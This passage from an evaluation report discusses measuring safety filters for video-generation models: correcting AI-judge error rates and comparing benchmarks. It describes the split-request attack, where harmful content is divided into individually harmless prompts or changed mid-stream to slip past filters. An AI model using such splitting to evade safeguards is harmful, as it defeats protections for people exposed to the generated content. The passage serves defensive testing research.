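Specificity is the share of harmless videos that the judge correctly calls harmless. Suppose the judge in the invented test has a recall of 82.8% and a specificity of 97%. Correcting for its errors raises the per-prompt check's rate of harmful videos from divided requests from 38% to 44%, and lowers the sequence check's from 9% to 7.5%. An unchecked judge proportionally distorts low rates most. The 3% from whole requests falls to zero, because a judge that wrongly flags 3% of harmless videos would report 3% even if none were harmful.

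The corrected rate is also an estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting it with an interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test and the human audit. With an audit of only 50 videos, the interval can stay wide no matter how many videos the judge has scored.

The judge may also be more accurate on one kind of video than another, which is a harder problem. Fiedler compared two language models' answers to biology questions, using a third model as the judge. The formula's denominator, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Applying the same correction to both could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

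The same could easily happen with split requests, because harm that builds up over several scenes is harder to recognise. Suppose 40% of the videos are harmful whether the request was whole or divided, and the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless videos. If its recall is 90% for whole requests and 60% for divided ones, it will flag about 38% and 26% of the videos respectively. The tester would conclude that dividing a request makes the result safer, when only the judge's recall differs. Auditing the judge separately on whole and divided requests would reveal this. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality for each group being compared, with intervals, before trusting any corrected difference.

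Some material may be too difficult for current AI judges. Jiang and colleagues had three AI models judge videos with sound, and all three agreed on only 62.29% of the results. The models tended to miss harm that came from picture and sound together. Three experts then judged all 32,592 videos and all agreed on 96.26%. A test of 200 forbidden videos, like the invented one, is small enough for people to judge every video.

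For the ChatGPT Images 2.0 figures, OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgments from its grader on each image. This reduces random errors, but the grader can still misapply a rule the same way all ten times. The card describes no check against human judgment.

### What current benchmarks leave untested

Several benchmarks from 2026 are related to split requests but don't cover them. SafeGen-Bench, from Ma and colleagues, contains prompts and starting pictures. VVA-Bench contains marked pictures and was built by Sun and colleagues to test VPA-Guard. Multi2AV-Safety, from Jiang and colleagues, contains mixed inputs. The table also includes the experiment in which Cao and colleagues changed the prompt mid-stream.

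| Test | Forbidden cases | Acceptable cases | Each part harmless alone | Parts arrive one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen-Bench | 392 | None | In some cases | No |
| VVA-Bench | 452 | 45 | In many cases | No |
| Multi2AV-Safety | 11,024 | 550 | In 1,450 cases | No |
| Mid-stream changes | 240 | 120 | Not required | Yes |

SafeGen-Bench has no acceptable cases, so it can't measure how often a filter blocks them by mistake. Ma and colleagues showed that checking the text and the picture separately fails, but they didn't test a filter that reads both, so their results don't show how much a joint check would help. They used GPT-4o to judge harm and relied on earlier research for evidence that its judgments agree with people's. The five video models date from around 2024, and current models follow prompts much better, so the same inputs would probably produce higher harm rates now.

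VVA-Bench has the best approach to acceptable cases. Where possible, Sun and colleagues matched a forbidden case with an acceptable one that uses the same kind of mark, such as an arrow, for a harmless purpose. A filter can't do well on these acceptable cases by blocking every arrow. But there are only nine acceptable cases for each kind of mark, so one wrong block changes the false-positive rate for that kind by 11 percentage points.

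Its harmfulness score would also be a poor fit for split requests. The score rates the picture, the text and the two together from 1 to 5, and gives more weight to cases with more harmful inputs. If the picture and the text were each harmless but as harmful as possible together, the case would count only 60% as much as one with the top rating on all three. A harmful video made from a split request should not count for less because the parts of the request are harmless on their own.

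Multi2AV-Safety is much larger, but each case is a single request, so a filter never needs to use earlier prompts. None of the four tests runs the same request both whole and split, has a session of more than two prompts, or includes edits that remove something from the video.
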